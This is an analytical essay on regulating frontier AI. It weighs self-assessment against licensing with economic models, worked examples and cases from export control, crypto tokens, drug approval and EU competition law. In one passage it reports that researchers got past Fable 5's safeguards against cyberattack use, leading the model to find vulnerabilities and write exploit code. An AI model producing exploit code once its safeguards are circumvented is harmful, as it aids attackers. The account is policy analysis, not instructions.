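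Britain's proposed clause has drawn similar criticism. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objects to its "very broad discretion" and fears that developers will release their models later in Britain. The article cites a Centre for the Governance of AI finding that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Britain had no power to stop a release, so such a power cannot have caused the British delays, but they do show that companies sometimes launch later in a smaller market when they expect legal trouble there. A vague new power would give them another reason to do so.

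These two objections imply opposite changes to the trigger, but they matter at different stages. A mistaken pause of a few weeks loses a developer some sales, while a mistaken release of a very dangerous model might kill many people. Weak evidence can therefore justify a short pause, but it cannot justify keeping a model off the market for a year. The FRONTIER Act broadly follows this logic by requiring more evidence as the restriction gets longer, though a developer should arguably be able to go to court before day 45.

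### What the companies stand to gain

Anthropic has an obvious interest in making models hard to block. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) notes that June's export controls cut off access to two Anthropic models for nearly three weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company was fighting the Pentagon in court and preparing to go public when it published its framework. Its draft would let federal bodies suspend a frontier model only through the court procedure. Investors would presumably value a company more if officials could not shut down its main product overnight.

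Google has a stake in who writes the standards. An industry-backed body would probably draw its experts from the largest developers and might treat their existing practices as the norm. That could make the standards realistic, but also easy for Google to meet and expensive for a newer rival with different methods. Federal oversight would correct this only if officials could reject the body's standards and had enough expertise to know when they should.

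Anthropic has a stake in the matter, but it also has good reason to object to orders issued without published evidence or a chance to appeal. Congress can forbid such orders without requiring the government to win a lawsuit before pausing a model. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This protection depends on the reason officials give, so an administration that cited concern about foreign access to a model could probably still use export controls.

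## What economic theory predicts about each regime

Economists have studied the choice between self-assessment and licensing mostly for accidents, pollution and new drugs. In their models, a self-assessing firm weighs its profit against the fine or damages it expects to pay, and a licence applicant weighs its profit against the chance of refusal. Some models add an official who can order a product off the market, which corresponds to a power to stop. The results depend heavily on what the firm knows, whether it can pay for the harm it causes, and whether anyone can undo a release.

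### A worked example

Suppose a release is worth 100 to a developer, in any unit of money. The developer sees a 30% chance that the law prohibits the release, and officials catch half of all breaches. A fine of 200 would then cost the developer 30 on average (0.3 × 0.5 × 200), so it releases the model. A fine of 1,000 would cost 150 on average, which is more than the release is worth, so the developer withholds a model that is probably lawful. The developer switches from releasing to withholding at a fine of about 667. If the law caps the fine at 20, the average cost is only 9 even when a breach is 90% likely, so the fine does not deter the release.

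Now the developer needs approval from a reviewer who is right 90% of the time. Applying costs 5, and the delay reduces the value of an approved release from 100 to 90. The reviewer correctly approves 63% of releases (0.7 × 0.9) and mistakenly approves 3% (0.3 × 0.1), so the chance of approval is 0.66. The developer's expected payoff from applying is 0.66 × 90 − 5 = 54.4, so it applies. The table shows the outcomes for 100 such releases, of which 70 are lawful and 30 are prohibited.

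| Rule | Developer's expected gain from going ahead | Lawful releases lost, out of 70 | Prohibited releases made, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 20 | 97 | 0 | 30 |
| Fine of 200 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Fine of 1,000 | −50, so it withholds | 70 | 0 |
| Review | 54.4 | 7 | 3 |

The developer would rather face the fine of 200 than the review. The best regime for the public depends on how much harm a prohibited release does. Let H be that harm minus the developer's gain, and assume that lawful releases harm nobody. The expected net benefit to society per release is then 70 − 0.3H with the fine of 200 and 51.4 − 0.03H with the review. The review is better once H exceeds about 69, which is less than the value of one lawful release. Above about 1,700, the expected harm from even a 3% rate of wrong approvals outweighs the review's benefit, and the fine of 1,000 does best because it stops all releases.

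If the developer knows whether its model is lawful, however, a fine of 1,000 costs it 500 on average for a prohibited release and nothing for a lawful one. It therefore withholds all 30 prohibited models and releases all 70 lawful ones without delay, which is a better outcome than any reviewer who makes mistakes can achieve.

Review also attracts bad applications. A developer certain that its model is prohibited would still apply, because a 10% chance of a mistaken approval is worth 9 and the application costs only 5. A higher fee would discourage such applications, but it would also discourage lawful releases of low value. A penalty for misleading the reviewer would deter bad applications with less effect on lawful releases.

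### Vague standards

The developer in the example can only release or withhold. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, instead study a firm that chooses how careful to be without knowing how much care a court will require. They find that this uncertainty can make the firm too careful or not careful enough.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to add one more safeguard. Without it, the expected harm is 100 and a court would find a breach half the time, so the developer expects to pay 50. With it, the expected harm falls to 90 and the chance that a court finds a breach falls to 40%, so the developer expects to pay 36. The safeguard saves the developer 14 but reduces expected harm by only 10, so the developer would over-comply by adding it even at a cost of 12. If the safeguard reduced the chance of a breach finding only to 49%, it would save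 the developer 5.9. The developer would then not spend 8 on it, even though it would still reduce expected harm by 10.

In general, let x be the amount of risk the firm takes, B(x) its benefit, L(x) the expected harm to others, and F(x) the chance that a court finds x too risky. A firm that pays for all the harm whenever it is in breach chooses x to maximize B(x) − F(x)L(x). At the level of risk that is best for society, its gain from taking slightly more risk is

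[1 − F(x)]L′(x) − F′(x)L(x),

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which the harm and the chance of liability rise with risk. The first term is the extra harm that the firm expects to get away with, which encourages carelessness. The second is the extra chance of having to pay for the whole harm, which encourages caution. The firm over-complies if the second term is larger. This can happen even if courts are equally likely to err in either direction.

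The effect of uncertainty also depends on how courts calculate damages. If a firm in breach pays only for the harm beyond what lawful behaviour would have caused, the second term disappears, and uncertainty can only make the firm too careless. Economists have traditionally recommended multiplying damages to make up for offenders who escape, for example doubling them if half escape. Calfee and Craswell show that this multiplier is correct when firms pay only for the excess harm, but too large when they pay for all the harm, in which case courts should sometimes award less than the harm. *Probabilistic Compliance* (Raskolnikov 2017) uses another method to reach a related conclusion, that multipliers should make up for the chance that nobody detects a breach, but not for doubt about what the law means.

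The right fixed fine is L′(x)/F′(x). This is 10/0.1 = 100 for the safeguard that reduces the chance of a breach by ten percentage points, and 10/0.01 = 1,000 for the one that reduces it by one point. A very vague duty therefore needs very large fines, because extra care does little to reduce the firm's chance of being fined. This is a problem for any AI law that requires "reasonable" precautions and sets a low maximum fine.

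The most important assumption for AI is that a firm in breach can pay for all the harm. This plausibly holds for a leak of customer data or a modest fraud, where a vague duty may make a rich developer too cautious. It fails for a catastrophe whose cost exceeds the developer's assets. The same vague duty could therefore lead a developer to make its model refuse harmless questions and also to spend too little on preventing a disaster.

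Uncertainty also affects firms differently under the two regimes. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professors Scott Baker and Alex Raskolnikov summarize a model in which officials are more likely to pursue serious breaches than slight ones. Complying comfortably is no better for a firm than barely complying, but a serious breach is worse for it than a slight one. More uncertainty makes both extremes more likely, so it harms the firm. But it helps a firm that needs approval from a cautious regulator, because a refusal is equally bad however far the plan falls short, and more uncertainty raises the chance that the plan will look clearly lawful.

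If this is right, developers have more reason to ask for precise definitions under self-assessment than under licensing. They may also become bolder as their lawyers learn the limits of a vague law. Raskolnikov argues that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time, and that a regulator can respond by clarifying the law or repeating that it is still ambiguous.

### Knowledge and ability to pay

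*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists the four standard factors for preferring one regime to the other.

- Knowledge. If firms understand the risks better than officials do, liability lets them act on what they know. AI developers have only part of this advantage, since officials can ask for their test results.
- Inability to pay. A firm ignores any part of the harm that exceeds its assets. This favours regulation in advance, and it clearly applies to the worst AI risks.
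- Escaping a lawsuit. A firm also ignores harm that victims cannot trace to it. This is likely when a model gives advice to a criminal who never reveals where it came from.
- Administrative cost. Courts spend money only on cases that reach them, while a reviewer spends money on every application. With a few dozen frontier releases a year, this difference is small compared with the possible harm.

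For AI, the strongest theoretical argument against relying on penalties alone is that developers may be unable to pay them. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that regulation also falls short, because the regulator lacks perfect information, and that using both is generally better than using either alone. A licensed developer would then still have a reason to guard against dangers that the reviewer missed.

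*Incentives to innovate and social harm* (Immordino, Pagano and Polo, 2011) adds the effect on research. A firm decides how much to spend on developing an innovation, and higher spending makes success more likely. If the firm succeeds, it learns whether the innovation is harmful (with probability β) or beneficial, then chooses how intensively to use it. More intensive use always increases profit, as well as the benefit or harm to society. Officials find conclusive evidence about the effects with probability p, whether they investigate before or after release.

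They compare four policies. The first is no regulation. Under penalties, the firm acts first and pays a fine if officials find harm. Under "lenient authorization", officials approve the innovation unless evidence shows it is harmful. Under "strict authorization", they approve it only if evidence shows it is beneficial. The two kinds of authorization differ only when officials find no conclusive evidence.

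If fines have no upper limit, both kinds of authorization are always worse than penalties or no regulation. Officials can set a zero fine for mildly harmful uses and a ruinous one for anything worse. The firm then avoids the more harmful uses but keeps some profit even if its innovation turns out badly, so it still has a reason to do research. Approval is a yes-or-no decision, so officials cannot use it to treat mildly harmful uses differently from worse ones.

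The ranking changes if a fine cannot exceed the firm's profit, which is how Immordino and colleagues represent limited liability. A firm that earns 100 from a harmful use and has a 50% chance of losing it all to a fine still keeps 50 on average. No permitted fine will therefore deter the firm completely, but a regulator can prevent the harmful use by refusing approval.

Under their formulas, the best policy depends on how likely the innovation is to be harmful and how severe the harm would be. Suppose each unit of use earns the firm 1, benefits society by 5 if the innovation is beneficial and harms it by 2 if it is harmful, and officials find conclusive evidence half the time. No regulation is best when the chance of harm is below 29%, and penalties are best between 29% and 44%. Between 44% and 77%, penalties and lenient authorization do equally well, and above 77% strict authorization is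 best. If the harm is 100 per unit instead of 2, strict authorization is best once the chance of harm exceeds about 6%. Their conclusion that approval suits innovations "sufficiently likely" to cause harm therefore also applies to unlikely harms that are severe enough.

Strict authorization greatly reduces research. If the chance of harm is 30% and evidence is conclusive half the time, the firm invests 85% as much under lenient authorization as it would without regulation, but only 35% as much under strict authorization. This loss matters less if competition already drives firms to invest too much. Immordino and colleagues show that stronger private incentives to innovate, such as those from patent races, justify stricter rules. The race between AI developers plausibly strengthens incentives in the same way.

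The cap on fines is the assumption that matters most for AI, and it holds. It is even generous to penalties, because the maximum fines in the American state laws are far below the profit from a successful frontier model. Three other assumptions are more doubtful:

- The firm learns whether its innovation is harmful before using it. A developer with ambiguous results from a biological-weapons test has not learned this, so a penalty cannot make it choose correctly.
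- Approval is all or nothing. Most proposals for licensing AI would let officials approve a limited release, which removes much of the advantage that unlimited fines have in theory.
- Officials find evidence equally easily before and after release. Real use probably reveals more about common harms, which favours penalties for those harms. It is no help with a disaster that society needs to prevent the first time.

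### Approval as protection from mistaken penalties

A licence can protect a firm as well as restrict it. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) consider firms that are either safe or unsafe by design. Only the unsafe firms should take a costly precaution. After an accident, the court can see whether a firm took the precaution, but it sometimes mistakes a safe firm for an unsafe one.

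Suppose the precaution costs 30. An unsafe firm that skips it has an accident half the time, and the court correctly finds the firm unsafe in 60% of those cases. Damages must be at least 100 to make the precaution worthwhile (0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30). A safe firm has an accident a quarter of the time, and the court wrongly blames it in 40% of those cases, so it expects to pay 10 in damages. If its profit before damages is less than 10, it stays out of the market, even if its product would be worth far more to the public.

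A regulator can prevent this by examining designs in advance and reducing the later liability of firms it classifies as safe. Unsafe firms still face full damages, so they take the precaution. Such review helps only if firms receive less than the full social value of their products. If they receive all of it, Schwartzstein and Shleifer find that making every firm pay for the harm it causes gives perfect results without a regulator, because the only firms that leave are those that do more harm than good.

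The regulator must also be good at classifying firms. If regulators and courts make the same errors, regulation alone never does better than courts alone. Classifying firms before they act therefore has no advantage in itself, and the case for replacing courts with a regulator depends on the regulator's greater expertise. When regulation does improve matters, approval should usually reduce a firm's damages but not eliminate them. Schwartzstein and Shleifer would give approved firms full immunity only if the activity is so valuable that society benefits even when firms are negligent.

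Parts of Schwartzstein and Shleifer's theory fit AI well. A developer probably receives only part of the value of a model that helps scientists, and a specialist agency might judge test results better than a jury. But the theory's most important assumption, that firms can pay whatever a court orders, does not hold for catastrophic harm, a problem Schwartzstein and Shleifer deliberately set aside. The fear of mistaken liability is therefore a reason to offer developers official clearance for ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice, but a poor reason to give them immunity for a catastrophe, because a negligent release of a very dangerous model doesn't benefit society. Schwartzstein and Shleifer also do not discuss false safety claims, so their theory gives no reason to excuse a developer that obtained clearance by making one, the case that worries Londoño.

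### Learning after release

People often discover what a product does only after it is on sale. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) model a firm that tests a product at its own expense, releases it or gives up, and keeps learning after release. Everyone sees the results and updates the probability that the product is good. The best plan for society sets three thresholds for this probability: one for abandoning the product during testing, a higher one for releasing it, and one for withdrawing it if bad news after release lowers the probability enough. Without regulation, the firm would release the product immediately and never withdraw it.

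Liability alone gives the ideal result if the firm receives all the benefits of a good product. If it doesn't, making it pay for all the harm leads it to abandon testing and withdraw products too readily, so the best level of liability is below the full harm. Even at that level, the firm abandons testing too early and releases too early. If an official orders withdrawals instead, the firm keeps its profits until the order comes. It is then willing to test for longer than under liability that produces the same withdrawals, but it also releases sooner if testing is cheap.

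Under the third policy, officials control both release and withdrawal, while the firm decides how long to keep testing before it gives up. If a good product would bring large benefits to other people, the firm gives up too soon. Henry and colleagues conclude that officials should then make approval easier, tolerate more bad news before ordering a withdrawal, and remove liability. If those benefits are small, officials should keep the ideal thresholds and use liability to stop the firm from persisting too long with a doubtful product.

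This is the best theoretical support for approving AI models readily and watching them closely. It depends above all on the assumption that withdrawing a model ends the harm. That is plausible for a model on the developer's own servers but false once people have downloaded or stolen its weights. The danger of theft led Anderljung and colleagues to consider licensing development as well as deployment. The assumption that everyone sees the test results is also doubtful for AI, since developers hold most of the evidence.

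Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, model a regulator that can either block an activity at the start or allow it, learn its true effect, and then decide whether to undo it. In their model, blocking at the start is right only if the activity's expected effect is negative and undoing it would cost more than a certain amount.

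For example, a release might have a 60% chance of bringing society a gain of 10 a year and a 40% chance of bringing a loss of 20 a year, for an expected effect of −2 a year. Officials learn which is true after one year, and the model would stay in use for five more. If they can withdraw it for free, allowing the release is worth 28, which combines an expected loss of 2 in the first year with a 60% chance of gaining 50 over the next five. If withdrawal costs k, the value is 28 − 0.4k, so officials should block the release when k exceeds 70. If nobody can withdraw the model, the expected result over the six years is −12, and officials should also block the release.

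If a harmful release instead causes a loss of 200 in the first year, the expected loss that year is 74, which outweighs the later gain of 30 even if withdrawal is free. A model on a developer's own servers can therefore need review before release if it could do enough damage before anyone switches it off.

On this theory, officials should never block a release whose expected effect is positive, even if the release cannot be undone. This conclusion assumes that officials can learn more only by allowing the release. That assumption is too strong for AI, because further tests can reveal some dangers beforehand. A short delay may therefore be worthwhile for a release that is probably beneficial but irreversible.

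A regulator's power to reverse its decisions also changes what firms do. Ottaviani and Wickelgren find that the threat of reversal can deter a firm from a project that would, on average, benefit both it and the public, so a regulator may sometimes do better by promising not to reconsider. The threat can also lead firms to behave better to avoid reversal, or to make reversal more expensive. They mention Facebook's integration of its platform with WhatsApp as a possible example of a firm making a breakup more expensive. An AI developer could do the same by building its model into hospitals' and banks' systems, or by publishing the weights.

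### When developers and officials disagree about the risk

A fine affects a developer's decision only through the developer's own estimate of the danger. In the worked example, a fine of 1,000 stops a developer from releasing a model if it puts the chance of a breach at 30%. A more optimistic developer that puts the chance at 5% expects to pay only 25 and releases the model.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that can release an algorithm to everyone or first test it on a limited group of users, which may reveal how harmful it is. Part of the harm falls on people who do not use the algorithm, and the developer is more optimistic about the algorithm than the rest of society. If the developer and society had the same beliefs, making the developer pay for the harm would lead it to test and release as society would want. An optimistic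 developer expects to pay too little, so it tests on too many people and releases too readily.

The government could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm and adjusted for the developer's optimism. But to make that adjustment, officials would need to know what the developer believes, and a developer could reduce its tax by pretending to be more worried than it is.

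Guerreiro and colleagues propose a solution with two stages. The regulator first either permits a full release or requires a trial on a limited number of users. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether to permit a wider release or withdraw the algorithm. It never needs to know the developer's beliefs. This is a form of licensing review with a trial release in the middle, and they prove that it achieves the best outcome for society within their model. They compare the trial to Anthropic's voluntary limited release of Mythos.

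The recommendation in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) has changed between versions. The 2023 version found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was sufficient, and favoured combining mandatory tests with liability when testing is cheap. A later version put more weight on limited liability and differing beliefs, and combined testing with approval, but did not claim that this guaranteed an efficient result. The current version does make that claim. Such changes are normal in research, but they show how much the answer depends on modelling choices.

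Other recent work on AI, which Guerreiro and colleagues review, divides along similar lines. In Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), society learns about the risk of disaster simply as time passes, which is a reason to delay adoption. In Gans (2024), society learns by using the technology, which can justify faster adoption if the adoption is reversible. When the regulator is unsure how firms learn, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025) support supervised trials in which it adjusts the permitted scale.

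For frontier AI, the most questionable assumption in the two-stage design is that harm rises in proportion to the number of users, so that a trial on 1% of the population causes 1% of the harm. That is reasonable for misinformation or addictive products, but if a model helps people make pathogens, misuse by a single user might be enough to cause the harm. The trial would have to exclude such users, so it would reveal little about what they might do. If release is irreversible, the second stage also loses its purpose, and the regulator must rely on what it knows at the start.

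Guerreiro and colleagues also measure society's welfare by the regulator's beliefs. Their result therefore supports approval only to the extent that officials judge the risk better than developers do. If officials are too pessimistic, they will hold back models that would have made the public better off.

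## Which regime makes firms hold back lawful activity

Economic theory predicts that both regimes will reduce lawful activity, self-assessment mainly through fear of penalties and licensing mainly through delay or refusal. Researchers can measure a delay by counting the months until the product appears, but activity that a firm quietly abandons leaves almost no record. Estimates of lost activity therefore tend to be more complete for licensing than for self-assessment, which can make licensing look worse.

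### The Fable 5 export order

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

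On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use either model and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export".

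HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the company was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

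The administration blamed Anthropic, saying that Amazon had raised the alarm and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that an "is informed" letter does not need sign-off from the other departments that review licence applications.

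Anthropic tested the reported technique and found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the order stopped much harmless use and kept very little from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the rival models, so others with access to the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

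The department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, and extended access to their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June a third letter removed the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after nearly 19 days.

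| Who lost something | What the order required | What they lost | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign nationals using Fable 5 | A licence | Access until 1 July | The licence requirement |
| US citizens and lawful residents using Fable 5 | Nothing | Access until 1 July | No quick way to check nationality |
| Approved organisations using Mythos 5 | A licence for foreign staff, until 26 June | About two weeks' access | Both of these |
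| Everyone using Fable 5 after 1 July | Nothing | Answers to some harmless coding requests | A stricter safeguard |

The order never applied to American users, so their entire loss was over-compliance. Measuring that loss would require knowing how much of Fable's use was American. For foreign users, the licence requirement worked as a ban. To keep serving them, Anthropic would have needed licences covering every affected foreign national, as Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* points out. BIS can take 90 days to process a single application. Relief came from new letters, after daily talks with officials.

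Advance notice would have helped both groups. Within about two weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which now blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. If the department had given two weeks' notice of the order, Anthropic might have fixed the problem without anyone losing access. The technique would have kept working for those two weeks, but that is a serious objection only if it was as dangerous as officials believed.

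The staged release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows that early consultation can replace a disruption with a delay. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* notes that the release began on the day Mythos 5 partly returned. Because officials made their request before the launch, no customer lost a tool it was already using, but everybody outside the first group of approved partners had to wait, Americans included.

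The wording of the order also mattered, because Anthropic could not sort hundreds of millions of people by nationality in an evening, though it could restore Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. A second order of this kind might therefore affect American users less, though everyone would lose some privacy.

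The stricter safeguard causes the longest-lasting loss. Anthropic had already set Fable's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and passes them to a weaker model. Anthropic has said it will reduce these errors. Until it does, programmers lose a little lawful use every day, although no official has prohibited it.

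The order's legality is also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt and receives an answer never sees the model's weights or code, so the developer has arguably not "released" any technology. Commerce could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on large numbers of its answers. The department relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, yet it restricted foreigners from all countries. House members asked in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) whether the department had followed the notice procedure that the statute requires for newly controlled technology.

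Anthropic never tested the point in court, although The Next Web (2026) reported that one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued. A company whose main product is offline has a strong reason to negotiate even if it expects to win in court, because a ruling may take longer than negotiating. Firms can therefore over-comply with an official order as well as with a vague law.

### Suppliers and universities

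Export control also provides the best measurement of over-compliance by self-assessing firms. BIS publishes lists of foreign companies to which American suppliers may not sell certain goods without a licence, and it usually refuses to grant one. Sales to other customers in the same country are lawful unless another rule applies, and the supplier decides whether one does. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) tested whether suppliers also stopped selling to companies that were not on the lists.

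They matched 92 listed Chinese firms with 358 American suppliers, 176 of which had a relationship with a listed firm around the time BIS added it. They compared these suppliers with American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, for three years before and after each listing. Affected suppliers ended 50% to 75% more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers than the comparison exporters did, and formed 60% to 68% fewer new relationships with Chinese customers. The two groups had followed similar trends before the listings, so the listings are a plausible cause.

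Crosignani and colleagues offer two explanations for why suppliers dropped unlisted customers. Suppliers may have taken the listing as a warning that BIS would add more of their customers later. They may also have feared that an unlisted customer would pass the goods to a listed one, since the American exporter can be liable for the resale. Dropping a customer for the second reason was over-compliance in the ordinary sense if the customer was honest, but it was what the law intended if the customer was a front for a listed firm. Smuggling through such intermediaries is common enough that some of the dropped customers probably were fronts.

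The data also record when a relationship ended, but not who ended it. Some Chinese firms may have left first because they no longer trusted American supply. Listed firms did look for alternatives and formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers. The 50% to 75% figure is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the lawful business that suppliers themselves abandoned.

Most of that business appears to have been lost permanently, as the affected suppliers did not find replacement customers at home or in allied countries within three years. Their shares fell by 2.5% more than expected after the announcements, a loss of about $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. Liberty Street Economics' *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), a summary by the same researchers, also reports falls in revenue, profit, bank credit and employment. These figures include the effects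 of losing sales to listed firms, which the government meant to stop, so they overstate the losses from over-compliance alone.

Universities face the deemed-export rule whenever a foreign student might work with controlled technology, and many avoid it by refusing the work. Steve Eisner, Stanford's director of export compliance, said in Axios' *Trump administration's proposed export controls could hinder tech research* (2018) that Stanford, Harvard, MIT and other leading institutions "do not take export controlled work by policy", because they want every student to be able to take part. The law would allow such research if the university obtained a licence or used a team that didn't need one. Because universities refuse this research partly on principle, better guidance would not lead them to take on all of it.

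Unclear rules explain some of the caution. GAO's *Export Controls* (2020) found that official guidance left out the issues most relevant to universities, when the United States had more than 1.2 million foreign students. Sponsors can also add restrictions. FAS's *GAO Warns of Possible University Export Control Violations* (2006) quotes an earlier finding that government and industry officials were increasingly writing publication limits into contracts for research that universities considered fundamental. Research meant for open publication is largely outside export control, so such a clause can trigger controls on work that would otherwise need no licence.

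Two Swiss universities responded very differently to the same law. In October 2024 ETH Zurich tightened admission to some master's and doctoral programmes for applicants from sanctioned countries, a change that affected Chinese applicants most. ETH said it was complying with Swiss law. The University of Zurich adopted no comparable policy, according to The Japan Times (2024). ETH does more sensitive engineering, which may justify part of the difference. However, the applicants it now turns away have no licensing decision to appeal.

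### Tokens closed to Americans

Makers of digital tokens could not be sure whether the SEC would treat their tokens as securities under the Howey test, and many excluded Americans. The clearest examples are "airdrops", in which a project gives tokens to people who have used its software. Projects blocked American internet addresses or made users declare that they lived elsewhere.

In its 2025 *State of Airdrops* report, the crypto investment firm Dragonfly estimated that Americans missed out on between $1.84 billion and $2.64 billion from 2020 to 2024 because they were excluded from airdrops. It examined 11 airdrops that excluded Americans and, for comparison, the exchange Uniswap's 2020 airdrop, which did not. It based its estimate on the value of the tokens and the estimated American share of users.

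Dragonfly invests in token projects and wanted the law changed, and its $2 billion figure is a poor measure of the loss to society. Some of these tokens may well have been securities, in which case keeping Americans out was compliance with the law. Determined users could also disguise their location. And if a project hands out a fixed number of tokens, those that Americans miss go to other people, so much of the $2 billion was a transfer to foreigners. The loss to society was in the products that projects redesigned, moved abroad or never offered, and nobody has counted those.

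Token projects could assess their own compliance or ask the SEC for clearance. Blockstack, a software company, won clearance for a $28 million token offering in July 2019 under a simplified form of registration. The process took about ten months and cost roughly $2 million, around 7% of what it hoped to raise. Most projects thought it cheaper to exclude Americans. Much of the over-compliance arose because the legal boundary was vague and also expensive to clarify.

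Frontier developers would find it harder to exclude a country as valuable as the United States than to delay a launch in a smaller market, as some have done in Britain and the EU.

### Drugs delayed and drugs never developed

Research on the cost of drug approval began with the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). It studied the 1962 law that required companies to prove their drugs work and ended the rule that applications took effect automatically after a deadline. Peltzman used data from before the law to predict how many new drugs would have reached the market without it. The actual number fell from roughly 40 a year to about 16, far below the prediction. He found little sign that the share of ineffective drugs had fallen, and estimated that the net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their spending on medicines.

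Those missing drugs are the abandoned activity that is hard to observe in other fields, but the estimate of how many are missing depends on the prediction of how many would otherwise have appeared. The number of new drugs had already begun to fall before 1962. The thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects, had made doctors and companies everywhere more careful. Scientists may also have already made the easier discoveries.

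Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas addressed these objections in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) by comparing the United States with Britain, where controls were looser. They found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If Britain shows what would have happened anyway, the stricter American rules cut productivity roughly in half, rather than to a sixth as a simple before-and-after comparison suggests. Britain had introduced its own safety reviews by then, so the comparison may understate the effect of regulation as a whole.

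Later work separates delay from refusal more clearly. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for faster decisions, but did not change the legal standard for approval. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs companies later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of 56,000 years of life, as an extreme upper limit. Much of the harm from delay in this case came from a shortage of staff, which a government can fix without giving up the approval requirement.

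Whether the standard for approving drugs is too strict depends on the disease. Trials are normally designed so that an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of approval. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculated the error rate that would do patients the least expected harm, given how deadly each disease is. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, the best rate was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual standard was slightly too lenient.

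The exact percentages depend on assumptions about how many candidate drugs work and how harmful the useless ones are, so they apply to AI less safely than the general lesson does. A reviewer that applies one standard to every product will hold back too much where the need is urgent and too little where good alternatives exist. A model that helps hospitals repair insecure software could justify a different threshold from one that writes slightly better advertisements, if officials can limit each to its intended use.

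### Europe's switch to self-assessment

European competition law switched from licensing review to self-assessment. The EU treaties forbid companies from making agreements that restrict competition, but exempt agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm and reach consumers. From 1962 only the European Commission could grant that exemption, and companies generally had to notify it of their agreements to get one. Since 1 May 2004, under Regulation 1/2003, companies have judged for themselves whether they qualify, though the Commission, national authorities and courts can disagree later.

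The old notification system overwhelmed its officials, who had accumulated more than 37,000 cases by 1967. They closed most notifications with informal "comfort letters" that did not bind national courts, so companies waited for an answer that gave them limited protection. In its 1999 *White Paper on Modernisation*, the Commission counted only nine decisions in 35 years that prohibited a notified agreement nobody had complained about. Most of the agreements companies notified were harmless, and cartels did not notify theirs.

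Notification also led companies to over-comply. To avoid the queue, companies could use "block exemptions", regulations that cleared whole categories of agreement in advance. The older ones listed the clauses an agreement could contain. Companies dropped terms that were probably lawful but not on the list, an effect lawyers called a straitjacket. From 1999 the Commission replaced many of these lists with a simpler test for supplier-distributor agreements, based on market share and a short list of forbidden terms.

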